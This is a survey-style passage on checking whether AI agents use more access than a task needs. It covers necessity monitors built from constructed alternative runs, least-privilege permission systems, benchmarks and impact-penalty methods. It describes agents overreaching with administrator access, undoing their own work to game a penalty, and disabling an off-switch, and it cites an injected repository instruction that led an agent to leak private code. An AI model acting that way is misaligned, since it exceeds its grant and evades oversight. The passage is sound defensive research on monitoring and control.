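Chalupa and colleagues give a general condition for replacing a system's own traces with constructed ones. A generator *under-approximates* a set of traces if it returns only traces in the set, and *over-approximates* it if it returns every trace in the set and perhaps others. One may replace a set after ∃ in a formula with an under-approximation and a set after ∀ with an over-approximation, because if the new formula is true, the original is also true.

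This theorem is about confirming a formula, whereas a monitor for agents is supposed to report violations. A violation is the opposite of the formula for necessity:

∃π ∈ T. ∃π′ ∈ E. F(goal_π′ ∧ N ∧ S).

In words, some available run reaches the goal with a smaller footprint than some observed run. Both quantifiers are now ∃, so the generator that replaces E, the set of available runs, must under-approximate it. To report violations without false alarms, the generator must propose only runs that would have worked from the same starting point, with the tools as they were at the time.

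A more general theorem of Chalupa and colleagues relaxes this slightly. A constructed trace doesn't have to be right in every detail, as long as a real one would serve equally well in the formula. In particular, a generator may overstate a footprint. Suppose it proposes run s, and some available sufficient run s* uses no more than s in any amount. If s has a smaller footprint than the agent's run r, then

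f_i(s*) ≤ f_i(s) ≤ f_i(r) for every i,

with a strict inequality for at least one i between s and r. So s* also has a smaller footprint than r, and the alarm is correct. But such caution can also hide violations. If an engineer doesn't know whether the narrow tool costs one cent or two and enters two, run A no longer counts as smaller than run B, which costs one cent.

To confirm that a run was *not* excessive, the generator has to err in the other direction. For every available sufficient run, it must propose one that uses no more in any amount. It may include runs that wouldn't have worked. If even this optimistic list contains nothing smaller than the agent's run, nothing smaller was available. A company could use a cautious and an optimistic generator together:

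| Result | Verdict on the run |
|---|---|
| The cautious generator proposes a smaller run | Excessive |
| The optimistic generator proposes no smaller run | Not excessive |
| Only the optimistic generator proposes a smaller run | None |

If nobody knows whether the narrow tool was working, run A belongs on the optimistic list but not the cautious one. The monitor then correctly leaves run B unclassified, because the same trace is excessive if the narrow tool works (world 1) but not if it fails (world 2).

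### One check of run B

Suppose a generator can try out the narrow tool on a test record that the tool treats like any other. Suppose also that opening an administrator session costs one cent and the edit itself is free. In world 1, the check goes as follows:

1. The agent asks to open an administrator session on the whole table. The harness holds the call back.
2. The generator constructs run A, a single edit through the narrow tool, and tries the same kind of edit on the test record. The edit succeeds, and the new address is there when the generator reads the record again.
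3. The generator returns run A with its footprint of 1 record reachable, 0 deleted and $0.01 spent.
4. The monitor adds up what the agent's run will have used once the session is open: 50,000 records reachable, 0 deleted and $0.01 spent.
5. Run A is smaller in reach and equal in the other two amounts, so the monitor reports that the call would make the run excessive.

The verdict is already final before the agent makes its edit. Amounts only accumulate, so nothing the agent does after opening the session can bring its footprint below run A's. The harness held the call back, so it can still prevent the excess by refusing the session.

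In world 2, the trial edit returns an error and the generator drops run A. It may also try run C on the test record by deleting and recreating it. That works, but run C isn't smaller than run B, because it deletes a record that run B would leave alone. Neither alternative shows that the session is unnecessary, but that doesn't prove it is necessary, so the monitor gives no verdict.

When the monitor can reach a verdict depends on how the company counts spending. If the edit costs the cent and the session is free, run A costs more than the agent has spent when the session opens. The agent might still stop there, so the monitor has to wait for the edit, and by then the whole table has been exposed to mistakes. If the company leaves spending out of the comparison, the monitor can reach a verdict before the session opens, whether the edit or the session costs the cent.

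Suppose an engineer omits the trial edit to save time, and the generator always proposes run A. If the agent takes run B every day, the alarms are correct on the days when the narrow tool works. A better agent might read a status page first and open the session only when the page correctly reports that the narrow tool is down. Every alarm about this agent would be false. The share of false alarms therefore depends on the agent as well as the generator, and with an untested generator it is highest for agents that open the session only when they need to.

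### Where the alternatives could come from

Chalupa and colleagues tested their generators on simulated robots, queues and small programs, not on language-model agents. The three generators discussed here are proposals for use with agents, though a method related to each has been tested in another field.

A **planner** could search a model of the tools for a smaller run, but errors in the model can make its answers wrong. If the model lists the narrow tool as working when it is down, the planner proposes a run that would have failed, and the monitor raises a false alarm. If someone added the narrow tool last week and nobody updated the model, the planner misses the violation. The planner may also propose a run that uses information the agent didn't have, unless the model includes what the agent knows at each step. Even a correct planner may take longer than the harness can delay a call.

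**Replay in a sandbox**, an isolated copy of the agent's environment, could test an alternative by carrying it out. A similar, tested technique in computer security, secure multi-execution, runs a program again with default values in place of its secret inputs and compares the public outputs. Chalupa and colleagues count this technique as a generator. An engineer could repeat the agent's request in the sandbox with the administrator tool removed. If the agent still corrects the address, and the sandbox behaves like the real environment, the repeated run is a working alternative whose footprint the monitor can compare with the original run's.

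The sandbox can differ from the real environment in important ways. A simulated narrow tool may always work, even though the real one was down that afternoon. Emails and payments to other companies are hard to simulate. Copying 50,000 real customer records into the sandbox also creates a second table that someone could misuse. Made-up records avoid that problem, but they may lack the quirk in the real record that made the narrow tool fail.

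A failed replay is weak evidence that the administrator session was necessary, because a language model doesn't act the same way every time. Suppose the agent finds the narrow route in 40% of replays. It would then miss that route in three independent replays with a probability of 0.6³, so an engineer who takes three failures as proof that the session was necessary would be wrong in about 22% of such cases.

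A **second model** could read the request and the list of tools and propose a smaller run. This doesn't require a hand-written model of the tools, and it may find alternatives that an engineer would overlook. But the second model may also propose a tool that doesn't exist, be wrong about what a call does, or meet a slightly different request, such as archiving emails that the user wanted deleted. So its proposals alone don't meet the condition for trustworthy alarms. Chalupa and colleagues mention generators with a learning component only as future work.

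The queue experiment suggests testing each of the second model's proposals in a faithful sandbox. The monitor would then compare the agent's run only with the proposals that reached the goal. A poor proposal would waste time but not cause a false alarm, provided that someone can tell whether the result met the request. The second model may still share the agent's habits. If both default to the administrator session, neither will propose the narrow tool, and the monitor will miss the violation.

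## Does least privilege pick out one smallest option?

A company can also limit an agent before it starts by giving it few permissions, following the principle of *least privilege*. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", and *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies that sentence to coding agents. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted lack of access to be the default, so that someone has to add each permission deliberately. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) write in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that an agent should lose any extra right as soon as it finishes the action that required it.

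Many tasks have no sufficient set of permissions that is smaller than all the others, although the phrase "the least set" implies one exists.

### Holding a permission and using it

Least privilege limits an agent's *grant*, the set of permissions someone gives it, whereas necessity limits what the agent does. A grant is sufficient if it allows at least one sufficient run, and it is larger than the task needs if a smaller grant would also be sufficient.

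The four runs in the address example all start from the same broad grant, which covers the narrow tool, the administrator session, the delete function and the export. Their footprints differ because reach counts the records that the agent's calls expose during the run, not every record the agent has permission to expose. In world 1, run A is not excessive, but the agent's grant is larger than necessary, because permission to use the narrow tool would have been enough.

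Unused permissions are still a risk. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that a user connects to GitHub with a classic access token. To summarize the open issues of one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can open. The paper cites a report of a malicious instruction in a public repository that led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that could read only the one repository would have prevented this.

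An agent can also do more than its task needs with the smallest permission available. Suppose the smallest permission the company offers is "manage this record", which covers editing, deleting and recreating it. An agent with only this permission can still take run C and delete the record for no reason. Similarly, a permission to pay invoices may set no limit on the amount. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAuth, a system that is meant to prevent this by checking each call against the task. Its test set contains 100 tasks and 634 constructed calls that depart from them, which PAuth should block.

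The grant also affects which runs are available. If the company gives the agent the administrator session but not the narrow tool, the agent can't take run A, so run B is not excessive. The grant is still larger than the task needs, and whoever chose it is at fault.

### Computing a minimal grant

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that works out which permissions an agent needs for services such as Gmail and Slack. These services use OAuth, a standard that lets users give an application access to their accounts without sharing their passwords. The application receives a token with one or more *scopes*, each authorizing a list of methods, such as reading a message or deleting a calendar event.

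MiniScope arranges each service's scopes in a hierarchy, placing one scope above another if it authorizes all the same methods and more. The agent submits a plan that lists the methods it intends to call. MiniScope then chooses scopes by solving an integer program, an optimization problem whose unknowns are whole numbers:

minimize Σ_v cost(v) · x_v,

subject to Σ_(v authorizes call i) x_v ≥ 1 for every call i in the plan.

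Here x_v is 1 if the program chooses scope v and 0 otherwise. The condition ensures that at least one chosen scope authorizes each call. Zhu and colleagues set cost(v) to the number of methods that scope v authorizes, though a company could define cost(v) differently.

Picking the narrowest scope for each method separately can give the agent too much access. Suppose the plan is to find a record and then edit it. A scope called *search* authorizes finding and two other methods, while a scope called *edit* authorizes finding, editing and two others. If scopes are measured by how many methods they authorize, the narrowest scope for finding is *search*, with 3, and the only one for editing is *edit*, with 4. Taking both gives a total of 7, but *edit* alone covers the whole plan with 4. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be authorized in several alternative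 ways.

MiniScope asks the user to approve its chosen scopes for one operation, for the session or permanently. If a later request needs more, it keeps the scopes already approved and looks for the smallest addition. This can leave the agent with more access than if it had requested everything at once. For example, an agent that first asks only to find a record gets *search*, and if it later asks to edit the record, it ends up with both *search* and a scope for editing.

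Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with language models asked to choose the minimal scopes. Commercial models found the optimum in 70–83% of cases and open-source models in 20–34%. With the solver, they also found six real connectors between AI assistants and other services that had more permissions than they needed.

But the solver minimizes permissions for the agent's plan, not for the user's request. If the agent plans run D, MiniScope finds the least permissive scopes that allow an export, a wipe and a reimport. It doesn't compare them with the scopes for run A. The user may notice that this is a lot of access for one address, but the calculation doesn't show it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope also doesn't prevent needless calls within a scope the user has approved.

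A count of methods doesn't measure how much data each method can reach. One Google Calendar scope lets a program read public events, and another lets it read events the user owns. Both authorize the same methods, so MiniScope treats them as one scope. For the same reason, it would treat permission to edit one customer record the same as permission to edit any of 50,000.

Experiments can also identify unnecessary permissions. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the permissions requested in the rule files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Its program removes one permission at a time and reruns the task in a restricted sandbox. If the result still passes the project's functional tests, the task didn't need that permission.

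Removing permissions one at a time is more revealing than removing actions from a plan one at a time. Two useless actions can each look necessary, as in the cup example. This can't happen with useless permissions, because having an extra permission never makes a task impossible. If the task can succeed without a whole group of permissions, it can also succeed without any one of them. But the test can still mislead when permissions are interchangeable. If either of two tools can correct the address, the agent needs one of them but not both. Removing each in turn makes both look unnecessary, although there are two minimal grants, each including one of the tools.

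### Permissions that change during the run

Access that is minimal for the whole task may still be more than most of its steps need. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that must transfer a timeout setting from one file to another. The agent needs access to the second file for only part of the task, but an ordinary list of permitted files keeps that file accessible for the whole run. The paper's proposed system, PORTICO, grants access when the agent reaches that part and withdraws it when the part is finished.

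In world 2, the agent could similarly lose the administrator session right after the edit. The run's reach would still be 50,000 records, because the footprint doesn't count how long each record was exposed. A company that cares about duration could add a fourth amount, such as record-minutes.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) controls which tools the agent can see at each step. A risky tool appears only if it lies on a minimal path to the goal and a trusted source has confirmed that the agent may use it. For example, the email-sending tool stays hidden until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. Once the tool is visible, the agent can still misuse it by sending the wrong text.

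In these systems, a component outside the agent decides what to grant. Parkinson and colleagues also want to give the agent's planner, the part that chooses its actions, the cost of each permission. They call this *elastic least privilege*. An agent always holds a small *baseline* of permissions. It can request more within an *envelope* its owner sets, and a *ceiling* rules out certain combinations at any price. Extra permissions are leases that expire. The agent pays for them from a budget that refills over time. It pays for as long as it holds them, so it can save by returning them early.

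The proposed prices start from 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. They rise as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. One such combination consists of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. If φ is the share of these properties that the agent's session would have acquired, the multiplier is

s = 1 / (1 − φ).

The price rises by half if a session has one of the three properties and triples if it has two. The system doesn't allow a session to have all three. A session keeps a property even after the agent returns the permission, because the agent may remember what it read.

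For the address correction, the planner would see a much higher price for the administrator session than for the narrow tool. That gives it the information it needs to choose well, but Parkinson and colleagues concede that a planner has no inherent reason to save its budget, so developers would also have to give it an objective that rewards saving. They propose the scheme but have not tested it. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) examines a related idea.

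### When nothing is smallest

All these methods need a way to tell which of two options is smaller. In world 2, where the narrow tool is broken, the two runs that are not excessive have the footprints

f(B) = (50,000, 0, 0.01) and f(C) = (1, 1, 0.02).

Neither is smaller than the other, so the two are *incomparable*.

The comparison of footprints is a *partial order*. This is a relation ≤ with three properties:

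- x ≤ x for every x.
- If x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x = y.
- If x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z.

A partial order can leave some pairs unranked. One that ranks every pair, such as the usual order of prices, is a *total order*.

In a partial order, an element is *minimal* if nothing is below it, and it is the *minimum* if it is below everything else. In world 1, run A has the minimum footprint. World 2 has two minimal footprints, those of B and C, and no minimum. These two footprints form an *antichain*, a set in which no two elements are comparable.

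The definition of an excessive run still works in world 2, where B and C both pass. But no run in that world satisfies an instruction to take *the* smallest run.

### Microsoft's and Google's permission tables

In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) measured how often this happens with real permissions. Microsoft and Google publish tables of the operations each permission authorizes. Xu used 22,305 entries for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, and 23,852 methods from 517 Google interfaces.

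The tables are enough to order the grants without anyone's opinion of how dangerous each permission is. Let M(s) be the set of operations that permission s authorizes. A grant F, which may contain several permissions, covers

A(F) = the union of M(s) over all s in F.

A grant F is sufficient for a task when T ⊆ A(F), where T is the set of operations in the task and A(F) is the set of operations F covers. One grant is smaller than another when the other covers everything it covers and more. Xu listed every minimal sufficient grant for each task and counted the tasks that had more than one.

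| Source of the tasks | Tasks | Share with no unique minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Graph, on behalf of a work user | 493 | 29.8% |
| Microsoft Graph, as an application | 450 | 30.7% |
| Microsoft Graph, on behalf of a personal user | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, all methods for one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random sets of 2, 3 or 5 methods | 8,340 per size | 3.4–4.0% |

Xu generated these tasks, rather than observing them in use, by grouping operations that belong to the same resource or path or by drawing methods at random. Agents may therefore meet the problem more or less often than the table suggests, depending on how many of their actual tasks have a unique minimum. The row for personal users is based on only 24 tasks. In a third collection, with 1,500 tasks from 1,263 other interfaces, every task had a unique minimum, because those interfaces mostly record how a program logs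 in rather than what it may do.

One of the Google tasks is to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, a data-analysis service. Two permissions are minimal for it:

| | bigquery | cloud-platform.read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Methods authorized | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |

The *bigquery* permission reaches less, but it lets the agent change more. A company worried about leaks might prefer it, while one worried about damage might prefer the other. (Xu classifies methods mainly by the type of web request, so some of the 61 changes that a "read-only" permission seems to allow may be misclassified reads.)

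Minimal grants for the same task can differ greatly in how many operations they cover. For editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, one minimal grant covers 6 operations and another covers 265. For managing projects in Google's Firebase, the figures are 248 and 12,247. Xu found that the widest option was more than ten times as wide as the narrowest in 16.7% of the distinct antichains for Google's resource tasks and 27.5% of those for Microsoft's work users.

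The companies could remove these antichains by offering more permissions. If two grants are both sufficient, everything the task needs lies in their overlap, so a permission for exactly that overlap would be sufficient and smaller than either. Often this would be an intermediate permission within an existing area. In other cases, it would have to combine parts of services that the company deliberately keeps separate.

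### Scales and measures that disagree

Microsoft also gives almost every permission a privilege level from 1 to 4. Any two levels can be compared, so the scale can be used to compare even incomparable grants. Xu rated each grant by its highest level and found that 67.4% of the incomparable pairs for work users and 74.4% of those for applications came out equal. One such pair allows an application to list and create certain access grants. Both permissions are at level 4, although one reaches 11 endpoints (the addresses at which programs call the service) and the other reaches 355.

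A tie between incomparable grants is not wrong in itself, since neither is smaller, but a reviewer who sees "level 4" twice has no sign that there is a choice to make. The scale also gave equal ratings to about 61% of comparable pairs, in which one grant was smaller. When Xu counted each distinct pair only once, the tie rate for incomparable pairs differed from the rate for comparable pairs by only −0.6 and +3.2 percentage points. So most of the ties occur because the scale has only four levels, not because the grants are incomparable.

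Google has no such scale, so Xu reconstructed the five-level scale of FORTIS, a benchmark for agents, from the names and request types of Google's methods. Different versions of the reconstructed scale rated 90.7–98.7% of the incomparable Google pairs equal. A version based only on request types rated 92.0% of incomparable pairs equal for Google and 89.0–92.0% for the two main groups of Microsoft tasks. This suggests that the difference from the results with Microsoft's own levels comes mostly from the scale.

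Counting risks instead of assigning levels separates more pairs, but the counts can conflict. Xu scored each grant on four measures: the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services reached, and whether the grant reaches any administrative functions. Among incomparable pairs, two of these measures ranked the pair in opposite orders for 28.7% of Google pairs, 23.4% of pairs for Microsoft work users and 15.7% of pairs for Microsoft applications.

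On the remaining incomparable pairs, which are the majority, the measures do not conflict. In nearly all of these pairs, one grant is better on at least one measure and no worse on the others, so incomparability alone can make the choice seem harder than it is. For example, of the two permissions that reach 11 and 355 endpoints, the one that reaches 11 is not strictly smaller, because it covers at least one operation that the other lacks. Most reviewers would still choose it unless that operation was unusually dangerous. The choice depends on which risk matters more only when the measures conflict, as in the BigQuery example.

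### What six models chose

Xu gave the same kind of choice to six frontier models from different companies. In one experiment, every option was a minimal grant, listed either by name alone or with the number of operations it covers. In another, Xu mixed minimal grants with larger ones and told the models to take the grant with the least additional authority.

| Options | Decisions | Narrowest by number of operations | Smallest on all four measures | Another option was better overall |
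|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal grants, names only | 588 | 54.6% | 38.9% | 32.3% |
| Minimal grants, with number of operations | 588 | 79.9% | 52.9% | 12.9% |
| Minimal and larger grants | 1,708 | 74.1% | 66.7% | 22.1% |

"Better overall" means that another option was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. With names only, 63.3% of decisions included a grant that was smallest on all four measures, so the models could not have scored 100% in that column.

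In the mixed experiment, the models chose a minimal grant 99.0% of the time, so they would score nearly perfectly on a benchmark that checks only for minimality. Yet in more than a fifth of all decisions, another option was better overall. In 18.1%, the chosen grant covered at least twice as many operations as the narrowest one available. When the models could see the numbers of operations, three of the six chose the narrowest grant at least 95.9% of the time, while the other three did so only 53.1–76.5% of the time.

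These were choices from a prepared list with clear instructions. A working agent has to write its own access request and may never consider the narrower permission. The 99% figure therefore doesn't show that agents rarely ask for too much. It is also compatible with ToolPrivBench, where agents often chose broader tools than they needed.

Xu also tested whether programs that request permissions step by step accumulate unneeded ones, as happened with *search* and *edit*. Across 23,448 artificial workflows of two to eight methods, a program that always took the narrowest minimal grant for the next step ended with the minimum for the whole workflow 98.8–99.5% of the time. A program that always took the widest minimal grant ended with too much in only 5.5% of workflows. Each workflow stayed within one Google interface, and Google's permissions are finely divided and often nested, so the result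 may not hold for Microsoft's permissions or for tasks that involve several services.

### How benchmarks obtain one answer

A benchmark is easiest to score when each task has one correct answer. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers the model 20 *skills* in each of three areas. A skill is a written guide that tells the agent how to do a kind of task and what it may use. Each skill has a level, hidden from the model, from 0 for observing to 4 for bulk or administrative actions. The correct answer is the sufficient skill with the lowest level, and Li and colleagues designed the collection so that only one sufficient skill has that level.

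In the second part of FORTIS, the model has to choose a set of tools for a given skill. Li and colleagues compare the sets by

(highest level of any tool in the set, number of tools in the set),

and look at the number only if the highest levels are equal. Three tools at level 2 therefore beat one tool at level 3. If the model's set contains any tool outside the reference set, its answer counts as over-privileged. This can be too harsh. Suppose the reference set contains *search* and *edit*, and the model picks *lookup* and *edit*. If *search* and *lookup* have the same level and either would work, the model has asked for no more privilege than necessary, but its answer still fails.

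People also sometimes disagree about which option is smallest. Xu reports that FORTIS's annotators agreed on 193 of the 200 labels they checked. Most of the seven disagreements were about whether the true minimum was one coarse tool or several fine ones.

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) presents AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 terminal tasks. (PAuth's test set, also called AuthBench, is a different benchmark.) The model has to write a policy stating which files an agent may read, write or execute. A policy can be both too small and too large if it omits a file that the task needs and includes another that it doesn't. Yan and colleagues, according to Xu, define a partial order over policies but then choose the sufficient policy of the smallest size. They also acknowledge that the answer may not be unique, because different agents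 may complete the task by different routes. In the BigQuery example, by contrast, the agent makes the same call whichever permission it holds.

In ToolPrivBench, Yang and colleagues distinguish five kinds of risk: more authority, a wider scope, longer-lasting effects, bypassed safeguards and exposed data. A tool could be better than the alternative on one and worse on another. They avoid this problem by having human reviewers discard any case in which the difference in privilege is ambiguous.

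Clear cases make a good test of restraint. If a model picks the broad tool when a narrow one is plainly enough, the choice is clearly a mistake, and evaluators can score thousands of such choices automatically. A single number is also convenient for training. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a reward that includes measured excess authority. But such scores do not show how a model handles a choice like the one between B and C. On FORTIS's scale, the administrator session would presumably be at level 4 and deleting a single record lower. Run C would then score better, although nobody has asked the company whether it would rather expose its table briefly or delete a customer's record.

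### Choosing between minimal options

One solution is to give each amount a *weight* and add them up. Suppose the company assigns a price of a dollars to each exposed record and d dollars to each deletion. Run B then costs 50,000a + 0.01 and run C costs a + d + 0.02, so B is cheaper when

49,999a < d + 0.01.

If exposing a record costs a tenth of a cent, B has the lower total cost whenever avoiding the deletion is worth more than about $49.99. With positive weights, an excessive run never has the lowest total, because a run with a smaller footprint always has a lower one. The weights therefore only affect the choice among minimal runs. But someone has to choose the weights, and small changes to them can reverse the result.

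Weights can also have unintended effects. Iyer and Babu score each path by its length plus a penalty for each step, which is 0 for low risk, λ for medium risk and 4λ for high risk. Lower scores are better. When λ is above 0.5, three read-only steps score better than one irreversible step, as they should. But five medium-risk steps score 5 + 5λ, which is always worse than the 1 + 4λ for one irreversible step. Under the weights that Parkinson and colleagues propose, four write permissions add up to more than one administrative permission.

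A *fixed priority order* avoids exchange rates. If the company puts deletion first, B wins, and if it puts reach first, C wins. The rule is easy to explain and check, but it lets the smallest difference in the first amount outweigh any difference in the others. An agent that must minimize deletions first would expose 50,000 records to avoid deleting one duplicate. A company can soften this with limits, for example by putting deletion first only among runs that reach fewer than 1,000 records.

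Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the grant. MiniScope already asks for approval, but it presents only the scopes its cost formula selected. For BigQuery, it could show both permissions with the number of methods, services and possible changes for each. Xu similarly proposes that benchmarks report which minimal grant a model chose and how it scored on each measure.

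People can answer only so many of these questions. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, which suggests that many of them don't weigh each request carefully. A company could therefore set a rule for ordinary cases and ask a person only when the options differ greatly and the measures conflict. In world 2, the person would have to choose between opening all 50,000 records during one edit and briefly deleting one customer's record. Someone who knows that the billing system loses track of a customer whenever their record disappears would choose the administrator session.

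## What do impact measures compare an agent's actions with?

An impact measure compares what an agent did with a baseline, usually the world in which the agent did nothing. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If the designer rewards only the finished task, the program has no reason to avoid breaking things on the way. An impact measure gives it one by subtracting a penalty:

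total reward = task reward − λ · d(s, s′).

Here s is the current state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d is the distance between them, and λ is a weight the designer chooses. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) shows that most proposals fit this form.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates a penalty for side effects with two examples. In one, an agent crossing a room would save a little time by walking into a vase. In the other, an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable weight, the penalty outweighs the time saved but not the reward for the omelette. A ban on irreversible actions would also protect the vase, but it would prevent the second agent from making the omelette.

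### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. Suppose a colleague adds a new customer to the table while the agent is correcting an address. The table now differs from its starting state, so the agent is penalized for a change it didn't make, and it can reduce the penalty by deleting the new record. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior *interference*. In their example, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

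The second baseline is *inaction from the start*, the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The new customer would be in the table anyway, so the measure no longer penalizes the agent for that record. But the address would still be wrong, so the measure penalizes the agent for as long as its correction stands. If the agent gets the reward for the correction only once, it scores highest by collecting the reward and then putting the wrong address back, which is called *offsetting*. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back so that it falls off the end and breaks.

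*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third baseline, *inaction at each step*, to prevent this. It compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has already done. The agent receives one penalty for the correction and would receive a second for putting the wrong address back. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this baseline for the same reason.

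This baseline fails when an agent ought to clean up after itself. Once the agent in run D has wiped the table, doing nothing leaves it empty, so the empty table becomes the baseline. If the agent can import the corrected record alone, it gets the task reward and has no reason to restore the other 49,999. If d counts changed records, restoring them increases the penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a household example. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door.

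If the baseline is updated at every step, the penalty can miss delayed effects. When an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Researchers therefore simulate forward from both the state after the action and the state after doing nothing, with the agent inactive in each simulation, and compare the results. This requires a model of the environment.

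An agent undoes its own work both when it closes the door and when it restores the wrong address, but only closing the door is welcome. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the difference is whether the effect being undone was part of the task. A measure that compares the agent's actions with inaction from the start encourages both kinds of undoing, while one that compares them with inaction at each step encourages neither.

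### Relative reachability

The distance d also needs a definition. One candidate is *unreachability*, which in its simplest form is 1 if the agent can no longer get back to the baseline state and 0 if it can. An agent that has broken one vase already receives the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred more does not increase it.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* instead. It is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state:

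d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

S is the set of all states, and x stands for each state in turn. In a deterministic environment, R(s; x) is γ^N, where N is the smallest number of steps from s to x and γ is a discount of at most 1. If x can't be reached from s, R(s; x) is 0. Only permanent losses count when γ = 1, but delays also count when γ is smaller.

Take a table with two records, either of which the agent can delete for good. The table has four possible states, and with γ = 1 the measures are:

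| Records deleted | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Relative reachability penalizes two deletions more than one, but the differences shrink quickly. In a larger table of this kind, the penalty for deleting k records is 1 − 2^(−k), so the tenth deletion adds less than 0.001, and the penalty for wiping all 50,000 records is hardly higher than for deleting ten. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people care about them, which could correct this. The measure also penalizes recoverable deletions lightly. While the export in run D is intact, every state of the table remains reachable, so with γ = 1 the penalty for the wipe is zero, whereas the footprint includes 50,000 deletions.

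In the 2019 revision of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and distances on gridworlds, small boards on which a simulated agent moves from square to square. An agent using relative reachability took the sushi off the belt when the baseline was the starting state, and put the vase back when the baseline was inaction from the start and γ was 0.99. It did neither when the baseline was inaction at each step, and it also avoided pushing a box into a corner where the box would be stuck. Unreachability failed the box test with every baseline. The researchers chose the best weight for each combination after trying eight values from 0.1 to 300, and they gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. They acknowledged that the exact calculation, which compares all pairs of states, is not practical beyond gridworlds.

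### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a list of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward that the agent could still collect for goal i after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted by γ per step, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

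PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

and the agent's reward is

R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s), where SCALE(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅).

The reasoning is that an action that spoils many random goals probably also spoils what the designers care about, even if they forgot to mention it.

In the 2019 gridworlds, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. The agent could then no longer pursue any of the auxiliary goals, so every Q_i(s, a) was 0 and the penalty equalled the scale, which left a reward of 1 − λ for finishing. At the standard setting of λ = 0.67, the agent got 0.33. With any λ above 1, it never finished.

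The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, mainly to discourage an agent from disabling its own off-switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 for every step the agent stays switched on, and γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing for one step and then disabling it is worth 249. The penalty is only 1, even though a shutdown would have ended all later reward from this goal. Simulating inaction for several steps corrects this, because the switch then turns the agent off in the simulation where the agent did not disable it.

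By the same arithmetic, the penalty is small when an agent uses access it already has. Suppose an auxiliary goal requires the administrator session. After opening the session, the agent is one call away from the goal, which is then worth 0.996. If it does nothing, it is two calls away, and the goal is worth about 0.992. Opening all 50,000 records changes the agent's attainable reward by only 0.004, because the agent was already free to open them. Comparing with simulated inaction doesn't help, since the session remains available. The penalty would be large if the agent accepted a permission that it could not get later. It measures changes in what the agent *can* do, so it is closer to a judgment about the permissions the agent was granted than about how it used them during the run.

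*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules, and warned that impact measures needed more research before they could handle large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used the game for a larger test of attainable utility preservation, with a single auxiliary goal that a neural network derived from random exploration. Side effects were changes to green cells that the task reward ignored. In a task where new cells kept appearing at random, the agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent trained without a penalty.

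In another SafeLife task, the method removed only about a quarter of the side effects. Turner and colleagues tested the agents in the environments where they were trained, so these figures don't measure how well the agents' caution carries over to new ones. When Turner and colleagues raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

### Future tasks

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues reward the agent for remaining able to do other tasks afterwards. Each possible future task consists of reaching some state. Suppose this takes n steps from where the agent's actions have led and n′ steps from where inaction from the start would have led. In a world without chance, the task contributes

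γ^max(n, n′)

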